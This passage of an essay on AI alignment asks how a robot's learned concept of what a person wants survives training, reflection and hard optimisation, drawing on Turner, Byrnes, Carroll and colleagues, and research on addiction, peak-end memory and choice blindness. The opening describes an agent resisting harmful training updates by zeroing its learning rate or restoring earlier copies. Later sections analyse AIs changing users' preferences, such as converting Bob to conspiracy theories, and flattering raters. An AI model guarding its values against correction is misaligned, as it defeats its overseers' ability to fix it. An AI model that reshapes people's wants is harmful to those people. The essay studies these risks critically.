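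*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how the agent could guard against harmful updates. It could test an update on a copy of itself and reject any change it couldn't interpret. If it saw a harmful update coming, it could briefly set its learning rate to zero. It could also restore an earlier copy of itself after a harmful update, but only if it still wanted to. Turner thinks the agent would be in a better position than people trying to build a trustworthy AI, because it could read its own parameters and would be working with minds very like its own.

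Byrnes agrees that agents will tend to protect their desires. He imagines a man leading a disarmament project who refuses a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. He doesn't think the tendency is inevitable, since many people are glad that their desires have changed with age. He also points out that the tendency preserves whatever the agent values by the time it starts protecting its desires, which may depend on accidents of its training.

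These safeguards protect the value against rewards, but the concept can also change through ordinary learning, which the agent wants to continue. Turner listed this among his open questions. He asked whether his robot's wish to be near diamonds would still respond properly if the robot believed it had one body and later discovered that it runs on many computers in a server farm.

An agent that values diamonds could keep a set of test stones and check that each new version of its concept picks out the same ones. A good revision would change almost none of these judgments, so a sudden shift would be a warning. Ruth's robot can't use this test, because a better concept of what she wants should change some of its judgments. When it learns that she can't stand caraway, it should stop counting the seed cake as something she wanted. Rejecting every revision that changes a judgment would block that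 improvement, but allowing such changes might also let the robot conclude that she never really wanted the truth about anything.

The commenter who brought up Ra could think of no general solution except freezing both the values and the representations they depend on. This could work for a robot that only had to collect diamonds, but Ruth's robot would be stuck with whatever it understood about her in its first year.

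### Whether the value survives reflection

Soares's main objection to Turner's plan concerns the later stage when the agent thinks about its own values and tries to make them consistent. He argues that the outcome depends heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts among them. People care enough about one another that hardly anyone could kill a hundred thousand people one at a time, yet someone can still drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this might conclude that they should care about people they can't see, or that they needn't care any more about people in front of them than about people in general. Soares's other example is someone who loves mocking a rival group and feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but it won't necessarily be the feeling that survives.

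Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result won't settle on values that produce none. He agreed that a shard must be active while the agent is reflecting, not just strong in one kind of situation. A liking for mockery is at risk because it directly opposes other values, such as kindness, that are active during reflection. A shard for making staples would only compete with the diamond shard for materials, and the two could share, since some comets might suit staples better and others diamonds.

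In Turner's story, the shards benefit from such agreements. The agent's wish to look at a nearby diamond might make it miss the chance to acquire a hundred distant ones. If it acquired the hundred first, it could still come back to look at the nearby one, so a common plan would satisfy both wishes better. Turner expects the agent to rewrite itself accordingly and end up with one stable set of values.

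Commenters described two ways this could go wrong. One expected the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for seeking power or finding things out, to control the reflection because they would be doing the thinking. An urge to eat ice cream whenever one sees it may look, on reflection, like a quirk to plan around. Another noted that more educated and richer people tend to have fewer children, and thought technology had done more to help people satisfy other wants than to help them raise children. If so, lesser values can gain influence relative to a central one without anyone deciding against it.

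A more hopeful suggestion was to treat reflection as another training situation, in which trainers could get the agent to think about its own values and reward it for deciding in favour of more diamonds. This seems sensible for diamonds, since the trainers know which conclusion they want. With Ruth's robot, they would first have to decide how it should weigh what she wants now against what she would want if she knew more, and the robot would learn their answer, mistakes included.

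Ruth's robot would also face conflicts that sharing can't settle. Suppose it has one shard for giving her what she wants and another for her approval, and it finds out that a neighbour writes the letters she thinks are from her friend in Canada. It must either tell her or not, so it can't split this decision as it might split comets. On reflection, it might conclude that it had always cared about Ruth and that her approval was a useful sign of this, or that it had always cared about her approval. If the two had rarely conflicted before, its past would fit both conclusions, just as the museum's carvings fitted both ideas of jade. Its trainers could make the first conclusion more likely by training it on many such conflicts before it began to reflect.

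## Where psychology divides the concept of a want

A robot that learned the concept of "what he wants" from everyday behaviour and talk would expect a man who wants something to ask for it, reach for it, enjoy it when he gets it and be glad of it afterwards. Reading about psychology experiments in which these signs disagree could change the robot's idea of the man in an afternoon, whereas living with him for ten years would change it gradually.

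The man is Denis, who has smoked since he was sixteen. On Sunday he asked the robot to help him quit, and on Wednesday evening, after a glass of wine, he asks it for a cigarette. The robot also does his shopping and goes with him to hospital appointments, and it uses the same concept of a want throughout. If that concept divides as jade did, it is again unclear what the robot would value.

### Wanting without liking

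Under the early concept of a want, the robot should probably give Denis the cigarette. He is asking for it, his hand is already at his jacket pocket, and the robot has often seen him lean back contentedly after lighting up. Sunday's request counts against it, but that was three days ago and people change their minds.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe the experiments that led them to give up the earlier view that dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others, produces the pleasure of a reward. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in two of the brain's reward areas never ate, drank or pursued anything on their own. But when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as rats normally do. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system in other rats, the animals pursued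 food more eagerly but did not show more signs of liking it.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward and towards anything that signals it. They argue that in vulnerable people repeated drug use makes this system more sensitive, often for years, so that the urge grows without more enjoyment. In a ten-year study they cite, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often.

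The robot had treated Denis's urge, his enjoyment and his plan as a single want. Its actions would now depend on which of the three it followed.

| What the robot follows | What it does on Wednesday evening |
|---|---|
| His urge | Gives him the cigarette, and another when he asks again |
| His enjoyment | Gives him the one after dinner, which he savours, but not the ten a day he hardly notices |
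| His plan to quit | Reminds him of what he said on Sunday and suggests a walk |

The research would also help a robot that followed the plan. Cues such as an ashtray, a vivid thought of smoking, or the prospect of getting a cigarette can set off the urge. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke but typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over. The robot could therefore put the ashtrays away and keep no cigarettes in the house.

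Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own theory, and other researchers explain addiction differently. Some think that people with an addiction mainly seek relief from withdrawal. Others emphasise habit, and one psychologist gave himself as an example. He was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. According to *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, the sensitisation theory is useful but incomplete, because it neglects whatever normally restrains an urge.

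Some theorists argue that taking a drug is a choice like any other, and this dispute matters more for the robot. If they are right, Denis simply had one preference on Sunday, to stop, and has another on Wednesday, to smoke, so the robot has less reason to favor the Sunday preference. Robinson and Berridge reply that a strong urge distorts the choice. A person can resist the urge many times, but a single failure may be enough for a relapse. They have strong evidence that urges and enjoyment can occur separately. This doesn't show that a plan should always take priority over an urge, but Denis did ask for help with stopping.

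### Pain as people feel it and as they remember it

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, an ethical analysis, describes an experiment in which volunteers held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. Given a choice of which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and that its length makes little difference.

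Redelmeier et al. (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on 682 outpatients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for a short time at the end, so that the procedure finished less painfully. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, and their odds of returning for another colonoscopy were 1.41 times those of the other patients.

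If Denis needs a colonoscopy, under the early concept he should have whichever version he would choose to go through again, which may well be the longer one. An agent that followed his memory would ask the doctor to leave the instrument in a little longer, while one that followed his experience as it happened would ask for it to come out as soon as the examination was over. The extra minutes could also benefit his health if they made him more likely to come back and the doctor then caught a cancer early. Denis could choose between the two versions himself if the robot explained the trial to him beforehand, though knowing about it might spoil the effect.

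The peak-end rule is less general than its fame suggests. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, a randomised trial, 47 people did two extra minutes of easier exercise at the end of a hard exercise test. Their worst breathlessness explained 43% of the variation in how breathless they remembered being, and adding their breathlessness at the end explained no more. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that, for a demanding mental task, the worst moment, the end and the average each helped to predict remembered discomfort, but the total did not.

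How much the peak and end of an experience influence people's later judgment of it also depends on time and intensity. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that this influence weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks afterwards, when people rely more on general knowledge of what such events are like. It also cites a study of ordinary days in three national samples, in which people's time-weighted average feeling best predicted how they later judged the day, and they largely ignored how it had ended.

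This is reassuring for the trainer who asks Ruth every evening how her day went, because her memory of an ordinary day should be a fair guide to how the day felt. Her memory is more likely to differ from her experience of a short, intense episode, such as a painful procedure, a quarrel or a party that ends with fireworks.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people cited features that only the face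 in their hand had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Other researchers have often repeated the basic result. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists versions with consumer products, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. *Magic on the Menu* describes one in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams and picked their favourite. The researchers then turned a double-ended jar upside down, gave the shoppers what looked like a second taste of the jam they had picked and asked them to explain their choice.

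Suppose Denis chooses blackcurrant jam, the robot brings apricot by mistake, and he praises the apricot's sharpness. On the early concept, he has now said he wants apricot, so the robot should keep buying it. If the robot instead followed the preference behind his original choice, it would go back to blackcurrant. Following his explanation might also teach the robot that it can cover up its mistakes, since Denis would supply his own reasons for liking the wrong jam.

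His later preference might also be real. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like options more after choosing them and less after rejecting them. If believing he had chosen apricot made Denis like it, both jams could count as what he wants.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people often notice the swaps but don't object. The researchers ran computer versions of the task with 64 people and swapped 8 of 30 choices. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, people objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, people also picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened when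 the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they objected, as pupils tend to do at a surprise.

The explanation works less well for faces. In the second experiment, people objected to 60% of the swaps but later picked out only 29% of the rest, although their pupils had widened at these too. Grassi and colleagues suggest this is because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. They also acknowledge that people may have different reasons for keeping quiet when an experimenter does the trick by hand. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2023), the original group still regard choice blindness as a real challenge to the idea that the brain routinely compares what a person intended with what happened.

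Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which people noticed far more swaps when they cared about the choice. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of the swaps. But in Grassi and colleagues' own first experiment, a chance to win money made no difference, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness* found no effect of personal relevance among young people. The robot can probably rely on Denis to object if it brings him the wrong cigarettes, but it should ask him about the jam.

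### Prices, pay and how life is going

Denis would also like a second-hand record player, and the robot has to decide how much he wants it. Under the early concept, it could ask him the most he would pay. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published an experiment that casts doubt on such answers. They showed students several products, including a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked for the highest price each student would pay. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered about $16 on average for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth offered about $56.

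Their rankings were much more sensible, since almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball. How much someone wants a thing therefore divides into a ranking, which seems to reflect their tastes, and an amount, which depends partly on whatever number they have just come across. Suppose Denis wants a record player and has just read on a faulty sign that his train leaves at 19:90. A robot that followed the amount he named might bid too much. His ranking alone would show which of two record players he prefers, but not whether the robot should buy either of them.

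Later experiments generally found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Denis's answer is therefore of some use, and the robot can help him give a better one by telling him what similar record players sell for.

Two measures of flourishing, people's daily feelings and their judgement of their lives, can respond differently to income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a survey that asked Americans how they had felt the day before and where they would place their life on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. Both answers improved with income, but daily feeling stopped improving at about $75,000 a year, while people's ratings of their lives continued to rise. Suppose Denis already earns more than this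 and a firm offers him better pay. On these figures, an agent that followed his daily feelings would have little reason to recommend accepting, while one that followed his judgement of his life would recommend it.

In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found instead that daily feeling kept improving at higher incomes. He had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments. He and Kahneman then reanalysed his data, with Barbara Mellers helping to settle the disagreement. They reported in 2023 that feelings levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people, at about $100,000, while most other people's feelings kept improving with income.

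So for most people the two measures point in the same direction, at least on income. The division still matters for someone whose unhappiness money won't relieve, such as a person who is grieving or depressed. These studies compare different people at different incomes, so they don't show what a pay rise would do for Denis, especially if the new job took his evenings.

### Byrnes on wants that are a person's own

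A robot could accept all these findings and still think that Denis's plan to quit is really his own, while the craving merely happens to him. Byrnes gives a reason to doubt even this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks people treat a motive as part of their free will when they are glad to have it, and as an urge that undermines their will when they aren't. Nicotine causes the craving, but the plan has causes too, perhaps a doctor's warning or the death of Denis's father, so neither fits the everyday picture of an uncaused will.

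The line between advising people and manipulating them has the same problem. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the act to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. As with "firm" and "obstinate", the choice of word also depends on whether the speaker approves. People who become good at influencing others tend to see this as counsel or inspiration, which is why a book on the subject is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and doesn't have "manipulate" in its title. He expects an AI could do the same, gradually changing people's standards while still thinking of its influence as helpful advice.

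Byrnes reviewed the definitions others have suggested and found that none solved his problem. One is to compare what a person wants with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, and to penalise any difference. But even a true fact can change what people want, so this could penalise the robot for telling Denis something accurate about his lungs. A second is to ask what Denis would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but has no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to aim at it.

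A third possibility is an AI that provides information without caring what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes says this comes closest to people's intuitions, but he doubts that such an AI could teach anything difficult, because a good teacher has to care whether the pupil understands. Demski's idea of an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than its actions doesn't help either. Someone whom an AI had brainwashed into loving paperclips could still pursue them cleverly and unpredictably, and so would count as an agent. Byrnes guesses that none of these concepts has an exact definition that would be useful for alignment.

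Several commenters thought Byrnes was discarding too much. One pointed out that control theory, the mathematics of systems such as thermostats, can describe a system as steering towards something without any uncaused will, and that one can still ask what made it do so. Another described deception in similarly plain terms, as one agent telling another something false and the other acting on it in a way that suits the first. Byrnes replied that everyday wanting can include an incoherent idea of free will and still overlap with a well-defined concept. He also allowed that he might have given free will too much weight in the post. His main point was that nobody should assume an exact definition of manipulation exists, as one might for "sock".

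Another commenter argued that if a mind solves big problems by passing smaller ones to parts of itself, those parts mustn't overwrite one another's goals, so a capable mind must already have some working rule against manipulation. Byrnes answered that people don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater for a party keeps the party at the back of their mind, and so doesn't ruin the sweater in a hot dryer. The commenter replied that people do lose track of what a task was for and pursue it in ways that no longer help. Denis, for example, might become so absorbed in counting smoke-free days that he forgets he is doing it for his health. Nobody in the exchange could state the rule, so for now the argument only gives a reason to look for one.

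The replies about consent apply most directly to Denis. One commenter wrote that people can agree to be influenced, as they do in therapy or coaching, and that their agreement makes the influence guidance. Another answered that some people later feel their therapist manipulated them, and that people who agree to coaching expect to benefit but don't approve in advance whatever the coach may do. Denis's request on Sunday therefore covers hiding the ashtrays, but hardly covers frightening him with an invented test result.

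Byrnes seems right that a complete explanation of Denis wouldn't contain an uncaused will, but the craving and the plan would still differ without one. The craving rises when an ashtray is in sight and falls on a long flight, while the plan changes if Denis learns something new about smoking. A robot can represent those differences no matter how good its model of him becomes. But knowing the causes won't explain why the plan should have more authority than the craving.

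### Which wants hold together

Psychologists have kept the everyday concept of a want. According to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks to warn readers that they don't mean the ordinary sense. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes the ordinary sense as a desire with a goal that the person can state. Denis's wish to stop smoking is a want in this sense. Dopamine research gives no reason to doubt this, but it is evidence of a second influence on what he does. This is less like discovering that jade is two minerals than like a jeweller discovering that some of the stones in a tray of diamonds are moissanite.

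A better model can therefore correct the robot's mistakes about wants as well as divide the concept. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take a certain kind of dopamine medicine may develop strong new urges, sometimes to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. A robot with only the everyday concept of a want might conclude that such a patient had come to love gambling, and book him a weekend at a casino. A robot that knew the research would suggest that he talk to his doctor about the medicine. Similarly, a robot that knew Grassi and colleagues' results would suspect that Denis noticed the wrong jam and was too polite to mention it, so it would ask him.

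For most of what Denis wants on an ordinary day, the different signs of wanting agree. When he asks for tea, he feels like tea, enjoys it, has no plan to give it up and remembers it, if at all, as pleasant. The wants that look stable are those for which all these signs agree week after week, such as seeing old friends, sleeping well and not being in pain. His preferences also seem fairly reliable when the options are familiar and clearly different from each other, and so do his rankings, even where the amounts he would pay are not.

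The less stable ones include cravings, choices between things he finds nearly equal, exact prices, judgements of brief, intense experiences, and his view of how well his whole life is going, which can differ from how his days feel. These make up a small share of his requests but include some of the most important, and training on ordinary days would rarely include them. The old rewards would therefore fit an agent that follows his urges just as well as one that follows his plans, unless the trainer had included cases that separate the two sides of each division.

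Denis could settle some of them too. On Sunday, the robot could have asked him what it should do if he wanted a cigarette later in the week. His answer would have had causes, just as the craving did, but he would have had time to think and no ashtray in sight.

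## Pursuing a target that the agent can also change

A robot that is slightly wrong about what Denis wants will still bring him tea when he would like tea. It can do more harm if it pursues its target hard, because it then considers unusual plans. For these plans, the signs of what Denis wants may not agree at all, and some of the plans change Denis instead of his circumstances.

### How the parts of a concept separate

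An evening can be good for Ruth because it is pleasant and because it helps her friendships. The two usually go together, since both depend on good company. Suppose their correlation is 0.8, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match, and we score both in standard deviations, a measure of how far things typically lie from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, evenings that score 2 for pleasantness will average 1.6 for friendship, and those that score 6 will average 4.8. The gap between the two scores grows from 0.4 to 1.2.

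About one evening in 44 scores 2 or more for pleasantness, so Ruth has several a year. Only about one in a billion scores 6 or more. She will never have one by chance, but an agent that can compare billions of plans might find one for her.

An evening that scores 4.8 for friendship would still be far better than any Ruth has known, so the growing gap isn't a disaster in itself. The trouble starts when the robot designs evenings instead of choosing among those already available. A correlation of 0.8 could arise because four fifths of the variation in each score comes from shared causes, such as good company, and the rest from causes that affect only one score, such as wine. If an evening scored 6 for pleasantness by luck, good company would then account for 4.8 of that on average, and things like wine for 1.2. But a robot with a drug much stronger than wine could reach 6 without any company,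 which would do nothing for Ruth's friendships. The correlation came from evenings that nobody had arranged for pleasantness alone, so it is little evidence about evenings arranged that way.

Similarly, the pleasure, desire and list accounts of well-being agree on ordinary days but can lead to different outcomes when an agent pursues one of them hard. On the pleasure account, the agent might choose the drug. On the desire account, it might give Ruth a few wants that are easy to satisfy, and on the list account it might fill her days with exercise and Greek lessons that she hated. Byrnes discusses this worry, which the essayist Scott Alexander calls "the tails coming apart", in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. Byrnes has no remedy, and his plan is to hope that the AI's choice turns out well.

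### Whether diamonds escape

The properties of diamond mostly stay linked when an agent optimizes for them. Hardness and the ability to conduct heat both result from the same arrangement of atoms, so an agent can't increase one much by giving up the other. A mountain of diamond is still diamond, and the tests that work on a diamond in a ring also work on a piece of the mountain.

Even so, "more diamonds" can mean more stones or more diamond by weight. In a jeweller's shop, a tray with more stones usually holds a greater weight of diamond, so the gambles that Turner's trainers use to make the robot want more diamonds would strengthen a liking for number as well as for weight. A robot that pursued number hard could grind a one-carat stone into grains a thousandth of a millimetre across and own about a hundred billion diamonds. If the trainers thought of this in time, they could correct it with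 a set of scales and a few cases where number and weight differ, but they have no instrument that measures flourishing.

The robot's learned concept may also be less exact than a physicist's definition, so a powerful search might turn up something that activates it more strongly than any real diamond does. A commenter on Turner's story worried that an AI searching for the highest-scoring plan would end up with one that people could see was bad. Turner thinks values don't work by finding whatever scores highest. He also thinks training depends on the rewards for situations that actually occur, not on how the trainers would score every imaginable one.

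This is fairly convincing for a robot that chooses among a few plans at a time, but less so for one that compares billions, whether or not we call that maximising.

### Plans judged by present values

Turner and Byrnes also reply to a more extreme version of the worry, in which the agent deliberately fools its own concept. The robot might, for example, alter itself so that gravel activates its diamond concept. Turner answers that the robot would foresee ending up with a heap of gravel and fewer diamonds. It would reject the plan because it judges it by the values it has before the alteration.

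Byrnes makes the same point with the example of someone who loves the moon. If a villain threatened to blow up the moon, this person wouldn't alter their own mind to believe that the moon was a circle of white paper taped to their ceiling. A plan is a thought, and people judge a thought by the values they have when they think it. The person considering this plan still values the real moon, so the plan is unattractive. For the same reason, Byrnes doesn't expect an AI that values human flourishing to make itself believe that "human flourishing" is another name for hydrogen.

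The argument depends on what the agent values and on whether it recognises the plan as a deception. The version of AIXI rewarded for webcam images would accept such a plan, because it valued only the images. A robot whose concept of flourishing was mainly about pleasure could give Ruth the drug without deceiving itself, because by its present values she would be flourishing.

One commenter on Byrnes's plan argued that people pursue stand-ins for what they value all the time. Someone who knows the moon only as a white circle overhead will protect a white circle, even one made of paper. The commenter also mentioned bodybuilders who inject oil into their arms to look muscular, and groups of friends who value harmony but settle for avoiding arguments, leaving their quarrels unresolved.

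The commenter then turned the argument about present values against Byrnes. Suppose somebody tells the person with the paper moon that it isn't the moon. If the person accepted this, they would have to protect a rock hundreds of thousands of kilometres away, with much less chance of success. Their present values count the paper as a moon, so by those values the change would be for the worse, and they keep the paper. Judging changes by present values can therefore stop a shallow value from improving, just as it stops a good one from decaying.

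Byrnes answered by distinguishing three kinds of failure: the developers might attach the AI's value to the wrong concept, the AI might let short-term desires override long-term ones, or it might want the right thing but pursue it badly out of ignorance. He thought the commenter's examples mostly showed the last two. He said that somebody who simply wants enormous, odd-looking arms isn't making a mistake by injecting oil, though a friend might call the wish unwise.

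This is a reasonable way to talk about bodybuilders, but it concedes the point that matters for Ruth's robot. Suppose its trainer relied on what she said, so that it values "Ruth says she has what she wants". If it later learned that she often says so out of politeness, its present values would give it no reason to start caring whether she really has what she wants. Byrnes accepts that whether an AI should resist changes to its desires depends on whether those desires are good. He wants its desires to be mostly right before it can do anything irreversible, such as releasing a plague, because regretting it afterwards would not undo the harm.

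### Making it true by changing Ruth

Suppose Ruth asks on Monday for a walk in the hills on Saturday. If the robot values her getting that walk, talking her into staying on the sofa looks like a bad plan, but if it values her having whatever she wants when Saturday comes, the same plan looks good. Ruth really will want the sofa and will have it, so the robot isn't fooling itself. Judging plans by its present values therefore keeps the robot from changing its own values, but not from changing Ruth's.

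A robot that valued only the walk would have a different fault. If Ruth changed her mind on Thursday because her knee hurt, the robot would still want her to walk up the hill on Saturday, and it might try to persuade her to go. The trainers would discourage this with cases like the one in which she asked for a taxi in the morning and later no longer wanted it. But those cases reward the robot for following her latest wants, and a robot that values her latest wants can gain by changing them. To avoid both faults, the trainers would also need cases in which the robot had changed her mind. They could tell that her mind had changed from the slip on which she wrote her wants beforehand, but not whether the robot or her knee had changed it.

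Aiming at flourishing has this problem too. Byrnes concedes that his AI might stop people from becoming transhumans (people greatly altered by technology) because they would no longer fit its concept of human flourishing very well.

### Which wants should do the judging

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. The usual model of a decision problem has states *s*, actions *a*, and a reward for each step. They add θ, the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how the person would rate a step. The agent's action can change θ as well as *s*, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so a single step can have several ratings. The agent's total is then

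sum over steps t of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)

and somebody has to say which θ goes into it. It could be the person's state of mind at the start, at step *t*, or at the end.

The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a believer, who rates them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If it then leaves him alone, he returns to his original ratings. The totals over ten days are as follows.

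| Whose wants judge each day | Conspiracies every day | Bob left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's on that day | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

An AI that judges each day by what Bob wants that day will therefore accept one bad day to turn him into a believer. If it judges by what he wants at the end, converting him is worthwhile even over a single day. The same problem appears in another of their examples. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, and the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep to her plan. Alice ends up eating fast food and is perfectly happy with the assistant.

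Judging by the wants Bob starts with protects him, but it fails Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If the AI encourages him and he becomes one, he will hate it, but an AI that went by his initial wants would keep him writing poetry forever. The rule can also keep people in a bad state. If Bob was a believer when the AI learned his wants, and later lost his belief by chance, the AI would try to restore it.

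Other work also counts against holding people to their old wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from a person's past preferences gives their future self no weight. In its model of a population, people did worse the more closely the AIs kept to past preferences, though quick updating might offset some of this.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about judging an AI by the wants a person has at each moment. Suppose a person can have either of two sets of wants, and the AI can switch them once, permanently. If the switch would make the person more satisfied on average than they could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will score higher by making the switch. For example, suppose Ruth's walks give her 6 points a day and the sofa would give her 8 once her mind was changed, but the arguments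 needed to change it would lose 30 points. The extra 2 points a day would make up that loss after 15 days. A robot that planned a month ahead would therefore start arguing, while one that planned only a week ahead would leave her alone.

Planning only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some ways of influencing people are rewarded immediately. Misleading headlines get readers' attention today but make them trust the service less tomorrow, and a system that looks only one step ahead will choose those headlines.

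The paper compares eight rules, and most of the others fail because they let the AI do too little. One lets the AI act only if the person's wants develop exactly as they would have without the AI, which in most of the examples leaves it nothing to do. Another allows only plans that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI. Under this rule the robot could neither give Denis a cigarette, because on Sunday he doesn't want it to, nor take him for a walk instead, because on Wednesday evening he doesn't want that.

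Developers could instead choose one version of the person as the right one, but they can't work out which from the mathematics alone. In one example, Diana is tired and on her sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is exercising she is glad of it and wants more. The paper gives Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that depends only on those numbers must treat the two the same way.

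Carroll and colleagues made up these examples to prove that each rule can fail, so the examples don't show how often the rules would fail. Their model also leaves out people's preferences about how their own wants change, which might distinguish Diana from Bob. Byrnes, for example, has heard that occasional tobacco helps with concentration, but he won't use it for fear of addiction. He is happy, though, that marriage and parenthood have changed what he cares about. If Diana had hired the trainer to become someone who exercises, the nudge would be easy to defend.

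Current AI systems already have some incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues note that raters usually judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, which is close to judging it by their later wants, so training can reward flattery and misplaced confidence. The effect may be modest so far. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to chatbots before making choices, and concludes that existing models don't flatter people enough to polarise those choices. If anything, participants liked a more flattering version less. But the experiment concerned choices and doesn't show what years with an agreeable robot would do to Ruth's wants.

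### The norms of a good assistant

One response is to ask what kind of change is acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people whose moral judgements shift over time and argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes and may ignore others. If someone changes their answer after weighing all the information, the later answer should probably count. Developers can apply this only if they know why the person changed, which Ruth's trainer couldn't tell from the slip.

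Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment* and propose controlling the change itself. They argue that an AI should influence people only in ways that keep their values coherent, grounded in fact, protected from manipulation and acceptable to them on reflection. They review evidence that even asking people about their preferences helps to form them, so a robot can't avoid influencing people by only asking questions. They also note that societies shape some wants on purpose, for example by discouraging smoking. Their conditions are sensible, but each would be at least as hard to train as "what Ruth wants".

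In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that an AI should keep to the norms of its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. They accept that an AI could instead aim at what a person would want if better informed, and that this deals with changes that come from learning. But it doesn't help when someone's values change without the person becoming better informed, as may happen when they take up a new way of life, and it doesn't show what to do about wants that have adapted to poverty or addiction.

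In their ideal, a good assistant knows that it may be wrong about what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed one without pretending to know the best answer. It pays attention to the values behind a request and lets those values develop without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help someone take revenge. It still has to learn what each person wants, but it uses this knowledge to do its job well, instead of trying to make "she has what she wants" true by any means.

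This deals with part of the problem. The robot can give Ruth what she wants by persuading her to stay on the sofa, but that doesn't make its behaviour good, so the trainer can penalise the persuasion even if she ends the day contented. Trainers may also find the change easier than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people who rate chatbots already judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than reporting what they would like for themselves.

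The ideal allows the assistant to let Ruth's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but it doesn't specify which ways those are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide this collectively. An assistant that served millions of people could influence that decision too, since people's idea of a good assistant will depend partly on the ones they have used.

In ordinary cases, though, people apply the ideal without a definition. If rain is likely on Saturday, a good assistant tells Ruth and asks whether she would still like to go, rather than leaving the forecast on the table every morning until she gives up the idea. The commenter who argued with Byrnes about the paper moon thought that people resist a change in their values mainly because they distrust the process, and often welcome the change once they see that the process serves what they care about. The robot could use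 this as a rough test of its own conduct by asking itself whether Ruth would mind if it told her exactly what it was doing and why. She would probably mind about the daily forecasts, but hardly about the single warning.

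## People's care for things they cannot sense

A robot that valued what Ruth wants would value something it could never observe directly. People seem to do this all the time. Ruth pays ten pounds a month towards cataract operations for patients she has only read about, in a country she will never visit. She gets angry when she reads that a court in another city has jailed an innocent man. She keeps her late husband's grave tidy, though she doesn't believe he can see it.

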